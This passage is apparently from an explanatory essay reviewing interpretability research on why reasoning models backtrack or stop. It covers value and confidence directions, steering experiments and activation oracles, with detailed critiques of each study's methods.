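In the paper's example, the rule is to include a dash. The player first changes "The weather's nice today" to the past tense and gets −1. It then adds a dash and gets +1. The next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich", and the player applies the rule, writing "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it."

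The researchers subtract the average activation over "I just ate a sandwich" from the average over "and I absolutely loved it". They do the same in every conversation, always using the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, and average the results:

v = (1/|C|) Σ_c [mean(h_t for t in T_post) − mean(h_t for t in T_pre)]

Here C is the set of conversations, h_t is the activation at token t, and T_pre and T_post are the tokens before and after the one that satisfies the rule. Both averages come from the same paragraph, so its topic largely cancels out. The conversations used 50 rules, such as naming a musical instrument or including a semicolon, so the effect of any one rule should mostly average out.

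Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in imitation of Qwen, so the researchers could choose when the player discovered the rule. Qwen's activations therefore come from reading successes it did not produce.

To measure value in a new passage s, Jiang and colleagues average the cosine similarity between the axis and each token's activation:

val(s) = (1/|s|) Σ_t cos(h_t, v)

This number, the projection, is higher when the activations point more in the direction of the axis. It is not a probability, so a projection of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of success.

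On 25 new rules, the projection separated tokens before and after the rule was satisfied with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22. The researchers used layer 21 for their main experiments. The score shows that the axis doesn't depend on particular rules. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could also separate them well.

What the contrast measures is also unclear. A player who knows the rule should expect to succeed from the start of the paragraph, before writing the dash. The axis may therefore partly represent having just met a requirement, which differs slightly from expecting to meet it.

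The logit lens results are ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point to "positive encouragement" among the 30 tokens the axis promotes most, including Chinese expressions for "go further" and "bonus points". But the top two tokens mean "other problems" and "omission", and "again" appears twice, so the list would also fit a direction that represents finding fault.

### Confidence and backtracking without steering

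The more informative tests use tasks unlike the game. The researchers had Qwen answer 455 AIME questions, then added "Do you think your answer is correct?" and supplied the reply themselves. The projection onto the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, it was higher on "no", so the axis doesn't just track agreement.

They also sampled 100 yes-or-no replies per question and counted the model as confident if more than half were "yes". The projection over the last ten tokens before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Those tokens come after the solution, at the end of the added question and its formatting, so the model may have assessed its answer only because it was asked to.

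To detect backtracking, Jiang and colleagues generated ten rollouts per question and searched them for 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Actually" and "Let me recheck". At least one of these phrases appeared in 1,584 of the 4,550 rollouts. Those rollouts had lower projections on average than the others, even at the same distance from the start.

That comparison controls for length but not for question difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's activations before it writes anything predict whether it will succeed, so some of the gap could be present from the first token. Comparing the ten rollouts of each question with one another would control for difficulty.

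The projection also dropped sharply around the backtrack within rollouts. This result is harder to attribute to difficulty, because the question stayed the same. The drop could help cause "Wait" only if it began before that word, and the descriptions of its timing differ. The caption of the relevant graph places the drop "right before" the backtrack, but the main text places it "at" the backtrack.

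Reinforcement learning has a measure for such drops, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. If γ is 1 and the estimated value falls from 0.8 to 0.5 with no reward in between, δ is −0.3. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate groups of neurons that predict value and this error at each reasoning step. Those neurons would offer a second way to check whether a model's estimate falls before it turns back.

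An average drop can also hide a lot of variation. If the projection falls by 0.02 on average before a backtrack, every backtrack might follow a fall of 0.02, or a fifth of them might follow a fall of 0.10 and the rest no fall at all. The second possibility would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding, from their correctness probe, that models check many answers whose activations already indicate that they are right.

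### Steering in both directions

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Jiang and colleagues added it at every token to steer towards high value, or subtracted it to steer towards low value. They first showed Qwen a set of 400 partial AIME solutions and asked whether each would probably lead to the correct answer. Qwen replied "yes" more often when steered towards high value and less often when steered towards low value. When the researchers inverted the question, steering towards high value made "yes" less common, so the steering was not merely promoting the word.

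They then steered Qwen on more than 400 AIME questions, with ten rollouts per question. Steering toward high value reduced the share of rollouts with a backtracking phrase, and steering toward low value increased it. Results were similar at several neighbouring layers.

Jiang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions of the same size. Noise might therefore explain some of the effect of low-value steering, because Ward and colleagues got some extra "Wait"s from random noise. Noise is less likely to explain the reduction under high-value steering.

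But length might explain part of that reduction. Steering towards high value made Qwen's programs shorter, with fewer comments, and if it also shortened the maths solutions, they would have had fewer chances to include a backtracking phrase. Suppose each stretch of 500 tokens has a 10% chance of containing one. Then 41% of 2,500-token rollouts would contain at least one, but only 27% of 1,500-token rollouts would, even though the model backtracks at the same rate in both. Counting backtracks per 500 tokens would remove this problem.

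The programming experiment also shows that steering can change how confident the model appears without making its answer correct. In one problem, Qwen had to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string could turn it into another. Under low-value steering it wrote a long comment justifying its method, and under high-value steering it wrote only code. Both programs, like the one it wrote without steering, wrongly report that "ba" can't be turned into "ab", which takes a single sort.

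Other researchers have found a similar direction using a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models in a maze built from neutral symbols and extracted directions for rewarded and punished paths. Steering with the punishment direction caused what they call "pathological backtracking", along with uncertainty, refusals and negative descriptions of the model's own state. It had these effects even in models that had not been trained in the maze.

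Their result makes it more likely that a general signal that things are going badly can trigger backtracking. The signal seems broader than doubt about an answer, since it also leads to refusals. In *functional-wellbeing*, a partial replication, davidafrica found that the reward and punishment directions became nearly opposite in Qwen3-14B and less so in Qwen3-4B. This didn't happen in a Llama model, but that model never learned to solve the maze.

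### Raising confidence with an irrelevant word

Jiang and colleagues also found that training can raise the projection for reasons unrelated to the task. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each of 50 copies of Qwen learned to pick one arbitrary word, such as "accordion", from a list.

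After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. That word had the highest projection on the list in 36% of trials, up from 21%. The projection also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much as it did for words the copy hadn't learned to prefer.

The researchers then prompted 20 of the copies to use their word in function and variable names while solving programming problems. The programs became shorter and had fewer comments, as they had under high-value steering. Words that a copy had learned to avoid had the opposite effect, and other words had little effect. Using "keyboard" in names, for example, apparently made one copy write as though it were more confident, although the name doesn't affect whether a program works.

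The same thing could happen with a phrase like "the final result should be". If training had often rewarded what followed the phrase, the phrase might raise or lower the projection regardless of the arithmetic. The habit would then act by changing the model's confidence, so habit and low confidence would not be rival explanations. The experiment measured the length and style of programs and did not test whether a preferred word also suppresses backtracking.

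### Whether "it expects to fail" explains a turn

A reasonable hypothesis is that the model sometimes backtracks because it expects to fail. The projection onto this direction falls around some backtracks, and pushing it up or down changes how often they occur. But steering only shows that the direction is what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a "control handle". The model may not normally use the direction to control backtracking, and the direction may combine several concepts. A more direct test would be to cancel the drop just before a backtrack, leave the other activations unchanged, and check whether the model still backtracks.

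A low projection also probably doesn't always mean that the model expects to fail. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered copies. Replacing the variable names with single letters leaves a program working, but the axis separated these copies from the originals more clearly than it separated copies with real bugs. Among ordinary user requests, a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* had one of the lowest projections, though Qwen could surely write one. The axis seems to respond partly to how clear or familiar a task looks, and it is weakest on subtle errors such as a lost minus sign.

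The backtracking evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues also built an axis for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which could be used to identify satisfied rules with an AUROC near 0.8. However, they used it to study how the model treats evaluations, not to study backtracking. The Qwen rollouts may also differ from the long chains of thought in which most backtracking occurs. Fewer than half reached 2,500 tokens, while Qwen 3 32B averaged about 14,500 on AIME problems in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Longer reasoning may also make expected success harder to read along a single direction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe scored 0.64 at high reasoning effort, compared with 0.76 for a small network.

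Keyword detection makes its usual errors here, and it also counts a rollout with one listed phrase the same as a rollout with twenty. *ChainSearch* (2026) avoids keywords by using an artificial search task in which the model writes an explicit BACK step to return to an earlier state. Measuring the projection before those steps would show whether it falls before real changes of course or only before certain words.

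Like Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector, the axis can't show what the doubt is about. It gives one number per token, and that number might fall by the same amount whether Qwen's doubt is about the last subtraction or an earlier bracket.

The axis could still help rule out an expectation of failure as the reason for the −4006 turn. If the projection were no lower there than at similar proposals where the model commits, habit would be a more plausible explanation for the "Wait".

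## Stated confidence and the choice between stopping and checking again

When Qwen wrote "Wait" after −4006, it already had a complete answer and could have stopped. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied tens of thousands of such points in three 32-billion-parameter models (Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) to find out whether a model's confidence in its answer determines whether it stops or checks again.

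### How often models repeat their answers

A sentence counts as an answer proposal only if it settles on an answer. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 12" and "Let me make sure 12 is the correct answer" don't. A language model identified the proposals, and the researchers checked by hand that it hadn't missed the last one in a rollout. On 60 rollouts, about 89% of its picks agreed with the researchers' own labels, although they had also used those rollouts to refine its instructions.

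The questions ranged from grade-school maths to graduate-level science, with four rollouts per question. About 87% of the rollouts contained only one distinct answer.

| Model | Rollouts with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those rollouts | Average proposals in all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Distilled Qwen | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

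The paper reports an average of about eight proposals across all rollouts. Rollouts with a single answer averaged about six, so a model typically stated its answer and then repeated it about five times.

Doubt doesn't seem to explain all this repetition, because easy questions don't consistently get much less of it. When Qwen 3 gave only one answer, it proposed that answer on average 7.0 times on grade-school problems, 8.7 times on AIME problems and 4.1 times on graduate-level science questions. Kang and colleagues also found that their eight models proposed more answers on easier sets of maths problems than on harder ones.

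A backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" came right after 52% of Qwen 3's earlier proposals and 0.9% of its final ones. The model therefore almost always made another proposal after such a word, but it usually did so without one too. An average rollout had 6.9 proposals, so about three-quarters of the proposals with no backtracking word right after them still led to another.

### From a question about confidence to a direction

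Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Reasoning models are fairly good at judging how sure they should be. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they were better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 settings, and that their confidence changed as they reasoned.

At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues interrupted the model and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability p(d) that the model gave to each digit d:

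c = Σ d · p(d)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, its stated confidence is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1.

The researchers split the proposals at the median confidence and took 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations at "is", the last word of the added text. Directions from different sets of questions were very similar (cosine similarity of at least 0.85). The proposals ranked almost identically whether the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 100 or for "low", "medium" or "high".

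For comparison, a commitment direction was computed from the model's behavior. It is the average activation at the end of final proposals minus the average at the end of earlier ones. This direction should be good at changing whether the model backtracks, because it comes from examples of that choice.

They then added or subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the stated confidence and the probability that the next word was a backtracking word. The table shows the difference between adding a direction and subtracting it.

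| Model | Direction | Effect on backtracking probability | Effect on stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 59 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 56 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 65 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 64 points | 1.2 |
| Distilled Qwen | Confidence | 74 points | 6.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | Commitment | 81 points | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although it came from a different task and a different token. But the commitment direction changed stated confidence only 9% to 29% as much as the confidence direction did. Even those percentages overstate the commitment direction's relative effect, because many proposals already had confidence scores near 9, which left the confidence direction little room to raise them.

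The two directions are also almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the one where the confidence direction worked best. Perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour. As a toy example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and the tendency to stop increases with x + y, while stated confidence increases with x alone. Adding (1, 0) then raises both stated confidence and the tendency to stop, while adding (0, 1) raises only the tendency to stop.

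The commitment direction is a difference of means, so it contains everything that differs on average between final and earlier proposals in ordinary rollouts. If higher confidence were the main difference, the commitment direction would point partly along the confidence direction. Their low similarity suggests that confidence is not the main difference, although some of the mismatch may arise because the researchers computed the two directions at different tokens.

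The logit lens shows a similar contrast between the two directions. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promotes "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "uncertain" at the other. The commitment direction promotes the first token of the marker that ends the reasoning, and its opposite promotes "However", "But" and "Therefore". The commitment direction seems to act mostly on the choice of the next words, while the confidence direction looks more like a judgement of the answer, which later layers can turn into a digit or a "Wait".

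Cheng and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the direction only distinguishes late proposals from early ones, since a model's confidence tends to rise during a rollout. When they matched the high- and low-confidence proposals by position, the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The second was that the confidence question only makes the model report how likely it is to write "Wait". A direction built from that probability changed stated confidence very little.

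### Adding a confident sentence instead

Models often sound more certain near the end of a rollout, so a confident sentence might itself make them stop. The researchers tested this at proposals after which the model had backtracked. They replaced the proposal with a confident one, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or added a sentence after it. They also tried a neutral sentence, "So the answer is X". These are the results for Qwen 3:

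| Change at the proposal | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens | Probability of a backtracking word next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 83% |
| Replace it with a confident sentence | 13% | 84% |
| Add a neutral sentence | 25% | 80% |
| Add a confident sentence | 34% | 69% |
| Steer towards confidence at one token | 22% | 13% |

Steering nearly eliminated the backtracking word, but Qwen kept reasoning in more than three-quarters of cases. A lower probability of "Wait" is therefore a poor measure of whether the model will stop, and the large effects in the previous table overstate how much control the direction has.

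Adding a confident sentence ended the reasoning more often than steering did, but adding the neutral sentence produced two-thirds of that gain. Models often state an answer twice in a row just before they finish, so repetition may act as a cue to stop, and the effect seems to reflect this habit more than confidence.

The researchers also tried to create doubt at final proposals, where Qwen normally stopped within 256 tokens 98% of the time. It still did so 93% of the time when they added a hedged sentence, 82% when they replaced the proposal with a hedged one, and 70% when they steered it strongly towards low confidence.

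### Effects on whole rollouts

In one of the AIME problems, two finite sets of integers are cousins if they share no elements and we can pair the elements of one with those of the other so that each pair differs by 1. For example, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cousins. The task is to find the smallest possible size of a set with exactly 4,040 cousins.

A run of n numbers spaced two apart, such as 0, 2, 4, has n + 1 cousins, and the counts multiply if a set contains several runs far from one another. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, runs of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100 numbers give 4,040 cousins with 107 numbers in total. The correct answer is 107, but the construction alone doesn't prove that no smaller set would work.

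After trying several arrangements, Olmo 3 wrote that it couldn't find a better one and proposed 107. It continued, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller." Cheng and colleagues then had it write the proposal again while they steered it towards confidence, which gave it no new reason to trust the answer. This time it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, added "So I'll go with 107" and stopped.

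When the researchers steered continuously from an earlier proposal onwards, steering towards confidence removed an average of 4.2 proposals and 1,323 tokens from the rest of the rollout, and steering away from it added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Steering with the commitment direction removed a similar number of proposals. Accuracy barely changed, but the researchers had chosen strengths that kept it stable. At higher strengths the models broke down, and Qwen 3's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points in one setting.

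When the current answer is wrong, suppressing doubt makes the model slightly less likely to reach the right one. The test used wrong proposals on questions for which the model had proposed the right answer in at least one rollout. Olmo 3 went on to the right answer in 16% of continuations without steering and 11% with steering towards confidence.

In practice, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly from the first token. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points for Olmo 3, 0.4 for Qwen 3 and 1.2 for the distilled model. Only Olmo's drop is clearly larger than chance. Its AIME score fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it became overconfident while still choosing an approach. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of Olmo's loss but halved the reduction in length.

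### Does the model backtrack because it is unsure?

Stated confidence is only slightly higher at final proposals than at earlier ones. Across all models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15, against a maximum of about 0.59 because final proposals are rare. Comparing proposals within the same rollout, which removes differences in question difficulty, gave 0.22 against a maximum of 0.57. Even that may overstate the connection, since the final proposal always comes last and any general rise in confidence during a rollout would produce a correlation.

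The researchers also measured how far the activation at each proposal points along the two directions, without steering. They used a test set of 500 proposals per model, about half of them final. We can convert their rank correlations ρ into AUROCs:

AUROC = ½ (1 + ρ / ρ_max)

where ρ_max is the highest possible correlation, here about 0.87.

| Model | Stated confidence | Confidence direction | Commitment direction |
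|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Distilled Qwen | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The commitment direction does best because the researchers built it to separate these two groups. More surprisingly, in Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 the confidence direction predicts stopping better than the stated confidence it came from. The activations may hold better information than the stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single direction tracked how often a model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. But the confidence direction may also reflect how far the rollout has progressed. Cheng and colleagues used their position-matched direction for steering and don't report how well it predicts stopping.

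In the distilled model, the confidence direction doesn't predict stopping at all, although steering with it had a larger effect there than in the other two models. It still correlates with the probability of a backtracking word (ρ = −0.46). Unlike the distilled model, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 went through reinforcement learning, which may strengthen the connection between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to tell.

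Some rollouts also end in resignation. The output mentions how long the model has already spent, then gives the current answer without sounding confident in it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high confidence may be sufficient for stopping but isn't necessary. I doubt it is sufficient either, because Qwen 3 usually continued even after strong steering towards confidence.

Confidence predicts other decisions much better. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and test, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering moved the share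 of questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%.

"Commitment" means something different in those experiments. A model can't be right if it declines to answer, but it can check −4006 and still give that answer afterwards. So Qwen could have been quite likely to keep −4006 as its answer and still have checked it.

Uncertainty is therefore a possible explanation for the −4006 turn, but not a well supported one. The AUROC of 0.87 is for the same model, so it would be worth measuring the confidence direction at that full stop and at similar proposals where Qwen stopped.

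### Whether steering reveals natural causes

Cheng and colleagues caution that models may not naturally use the confidence direction as much as their steering results suggest. This matters for the distilled model, where confidence would have seemed to control stopping if steering had been the only evidence.

Steering can create activations that never occur in ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with several common methods, including one based on mean differences. A shift is often harmless because it has no effect on later layers. But the researchers also constructed artificial examples in which an altered activation triggered a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, producing the behaviour the experimenter expected. The experiment then appears to confirm a wrong explanation.

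The single-token experiments are vulnerable to this because, at full strength, the added vector was as long as the average activation at that layer. The weak steering, applied at every token from the first, used a tenth of that strength and still shortened responses. That is better evidence that the models are sensitive to the direction at more ordinary values, although the effects of even a small vector could accumulate over many tokens.

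Swapping activations between real examples is a more natural intervention. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked how confident it was. They then replaced the activation at the token just after a high-confidence answer with the activation from the same position after a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell more than it did when they swapped activations between two high-confidence answers. The altered activations stayed within the range of natural variation.

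The changed token came before the question about confidence, so the model must have assessed its answer before anyone asked. The results were mostly similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although its confidence information was spread across the chain of thought. Qwen may likewise have assessed −4006 as soon as it had written it. To test whether such assessments cause backtracking, researchers could swap activations between final and earlier proposals that differ in confidence, and see whether the model stops. They would have to limit the swap to the part of the activation that represents confidence, because the whole activation also contains whatever else leads to stopping.

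### Confidence in an answer and the value axis

The confidence direction resembles the value axis that Jiang and colleagues built from a guessing game. Both are differences of means, and both affect stated confidence as well as backtracking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the kinds of confidence found in earlier work could be components of a more general value direction. They also acknowledge that their axis may include quirks of the game.

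We don't know whether the two directions represent the same thing. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-8B, whose directions can't be directly compared with those of a 32B model because the two models' activations have different coordinates, so someone would have to build both directions in one model. Cheng and colleagues have stronger evidence on backtracking, since they tested three larger models, compared their direction with one built from the behaviour itself and controlled for position. But the value axis also applies before the model has proposed an answer.

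In principle, the two quantities can come apart. Let c be the probability that the current answer is right and v the probability that the model will end up right if it continues. If continuing has a small cost k, it is worthwhile when

v − c > k

Suppose k is 0.01. A model that is 95% sure of its answer, and would be 97% likely to end up right after a check, should check. A model that is only 40% sure, and would reach 40.5% by continuing, should stop. This would explain why a model sometimes rechecks an answer it is confident in and sometimes stops at one it doubts, both of which are hard to explain if stopping depends only on c. Training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise length would also keep k small and encourage checks with little to gain.

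That rule is a hypothesis, but models seem to have some of the information it requires. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that activations just after an answer predict both whether a model will detect an error and which errors it can correct. Stated confidence did not predict which errors it could correct. A direction for the expected benefit of another check might therefore predict backtracking better than a direction for confidence in the answer.

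## An activation oracle asked why the model is about to backtrack

Directions and probes reduce Qwen's state at −4006 to numbers. To get a reason in words, such as "it may have mishandled the sign", a researcher can ask an activation oracle what Qwen is unsure about.

### How an oracle learns to read activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made an oracle by copying the model they wanted to study, called the target model, and fine-tuning the copy to answer questions about the target model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The prompt never includes the text that the target model was reading or writing.

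Each of the three question marks in the row stands for one activation. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so if h is (3, 4), ‖h‖ is 5. If v is (0, 20), then v / ‖v‖ is (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length. The rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different lengths. When the researchers tried replacing h instead of adding to it, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training.

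The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | "Formal and professional" |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" (about Paris being in Italy) | "No" |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came before, or after? | The words themselves |

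In these examples, the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, gave the target model a personality or a rule to follow, such as acting like a pirate. The oracle had to answer questions about the prompt. The classification examples came from seven existing datasets on matters like sentiment, verb tense and the truth of simple statements. For context prediction, the oracle received activations, often just one, from a web page or a chat and had to write up to a few dozen tokens of the neighbouring text. This task needs no labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

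None of the three tasks uses a reasoning model's chain of thought or asks for the reason behind a choice. Three in five training examples teach the oracle to produce neighbouring text, which is good practice for text inversion. To limit this problem, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only one activation in two-thirds of the classification examples, because with a longer run of activations it could often recover the passage and answer from the text.

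### Why it might answer questions outside its training

Language models trained on a large and varied body of text can do many tasks that nobody trained them on. Karvonen and colleagues hoped the same would hold for oracles. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post that accompanied the paper, links the idea to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with plenty of data tend to overtake hand-designed ones. An oracle might work as a probe "on demand" for any property a researcher can describe in a sentence, with no need to collect labelled examples first.

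In the LessWrong discussion of *Activation Oracles*, one of the researchers explained that predicting the neighbouring text is trivial when the oracle can read it but hard when the oracle has only a few activations to work from. To succeed, the oracle has to learn what activations mean. The same researcher called this approach a bit of a "trick" and wasn't sure how far it could go.

One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The word appears nowhere in the text, so the oracle could not have got it by text inversion. Training on a variety of tasks helped. The oracle trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations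 of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 training examples, including context prediction still improved most scores.

The oracle is right 21% of the time, and it rarely expresses uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it wasn't trained to do so, and that it often answers even when its confidence is low as a result.

Another danger is that the oracle draws conclusions the model hasn't drawn. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues and report that the model believes the user is Irish. At −4006, it could likewise report that Qwen doubted the sign when it hadn't.

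Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already found evidence, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, that such methods can succeed without learning anything from the target model. They tested a forerunner of the oracle, trained only on the system-prompt questions. It averaged 64% on six sets of factual questions when given activations from a Llama model. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the input text and no activations.

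### The test on 2,300 turns

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the largest test on backtracking in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, using Qwen 3 32B as the target and its publicly released oracle. The 2,000 rollouts gave them 2,300 changes of course whose reason wasn't obvious from the preceding text. They took the activations from layer 32 of 64.

At each turn they asked the oracle three questions:

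- Is the model missing any information, and if so, what?
- Is it uncertain about something, and if so, what?
- Is it considering alternatives, and if so, which?

The oracle was supposed to say "not sure" if the answer was no. That phrase could mean either that Qwen had no doubt or that the oracle couldn't tell, and these readings lead to very different explanations of a "Wait".

None of the three questions directly asks why the model is about to backtrack, and all of them suggest that something is unresolved. If Qwen checks its sums out of habit, the right answer to each may be "not sure", which would have received no credit for specificity.

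The researchers also varied which activations the oracle received. One window covered the five tokens before the turn, another covered the full stop and the first word of the turn, usually "Wait", and a third combined the two. The activation at "Wait" is computed after the word has been sampled, so it partly reflects the word's effect on Qwen. That may help the oracle predict what Qwen will check, but it makes the oracle's answer less convincing as an explanation of why Qwen wrote "Wait".

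Each answer received scores for how specific it was, whether it was correct, and how easily someone could have guessed it from the tokens in the window.

| Stage | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All selected turns | 2,300 | 100% |
| The oracle's answer was correct and specific | 230 | about 10% |
| A language model that read the preceding text could not give the answer | about 100 | about 5% |

With three questions and three windows, the oracle could give up to nine answers per turn. Jakkli and colleagues describe the 10% as a share of outputs in one place and as a share of turns in another. If it is a share of turns, and one good answer out of nine was enough for a turn to count, the success rate per answer would be lower than 10%.

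An answer also counts as "correct" if it fits the transcript. An oracle that predicts Qwen will redo the last step gets credit even if it is wrong about what prompted the check.

The low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how high a perfect oracle could score, since at some turns what Qwen would check may not yet have been determined. The researchers could have sampled a few dozen continuations at each turn and scored the oracle only where most of them checked the same thing.

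### How much a text reader can answer

The text reader's filter removed 130 of the oracle's 230 successes, or 57%. The researchers had chosen the turns because the text didn't reveal the reason, so either the selection let many easy cases through or the reader guessed well.

It's tempting to treat the 100 remaining cases as ones where the oracle found something that no reader could. But some of them would be there by luck. Suppose that an oracle and a text reader each guess correctly on 10% of turns, independently of each other. The oracle would then be right and the reader wrong on

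0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

of turns, although neither has any special insight. To correct for this, we would also need the number of turns that the reader explained and the oracle did not. The researchers used this reader only to filter the oracle's successes, so that number is unknown.

Jakkli and colleagues did test two readers with less text. One, a language model given only the tokens in the window, such as "−4006.", got 0 of 181 cases right. The other was also given the user's original problem and got 51 right. The researchers say the oracle did better than both, but that text near the window explains a meaningful part of its performance.

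The second figure has no stated total. If it is also out of 181, the reader was right 28% of the time, nearly three times the oracle's 10% across all turns. The claim that the oracle did better would then make sense only if the 181 cases came from turns the oracle had already explained. Such a set would favour the oracle, which would score 100% on it by construction.

Neither of these readers saw the chain of thought before the model changed course, so their failures are weak evidence about whether the oracle detects doubt.

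### Changing the reason and keeping the tokens

The researchers tested whether the oracle's answer changes when the reason for backtracking does. They took turns the oracle had explained correctly and edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake or concern, while keeping the tokens in the window identical.

In one rollout, Qwen was verifying that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used an algebraic identity:

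(20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391

Qwen then wrote, "Wait, that's the same result!" The oracle replied that the model was "exploring the use of algebraic identities" to simplify the multiplication.

The edited version checked only the last digit. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the product should end in 1, and 391 does. After a note that this tests only the units digit, Qwen continued, "Wait, maybe check another digit." This time, the oracle's output described the model as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

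In both versions the oracle received activations for a full stop and "Wait,". Its answer changed, so it must have used information those activations carried from earlier text. The second answer also correctly identified what Qwen would check. But the words "units digit" came right before the full stop, and anyone who read that sentence would have given the same answer. The test therefore can't distinguish an oracle that detects Qwen's doubt from one that recovers the last sentence and reasons from it.

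The original answer describes the method Qwen had just used but gives no reason for the "Wait", even though the grader accepted the answer.

Many edits didn't produce the intended backtrack, which left 15 usable rollouts from maths, logic and physics. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of them. In 5 it gave the same answer as before, and in 2 it changed its answer but got the new reason wrong. All 8 correct updates repeated a word from just before the window.

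Those repetitions don't prove that the oracle was only recovering text. Models often doubt what they have just written, so even a perfect report of the doubt would frequently mention a nearby word. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant the new mistake further back and leave the last few sentences unchanged. If the oracle then named the planted mistake, nearby words couldn't explain its answer.

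The seven failures cast some doubt on the grading of the original answers. The researchers describe the oracle's answers in those cases as vague, so its answers before the edit may not have identified the reason either.

### The same words in a different situation

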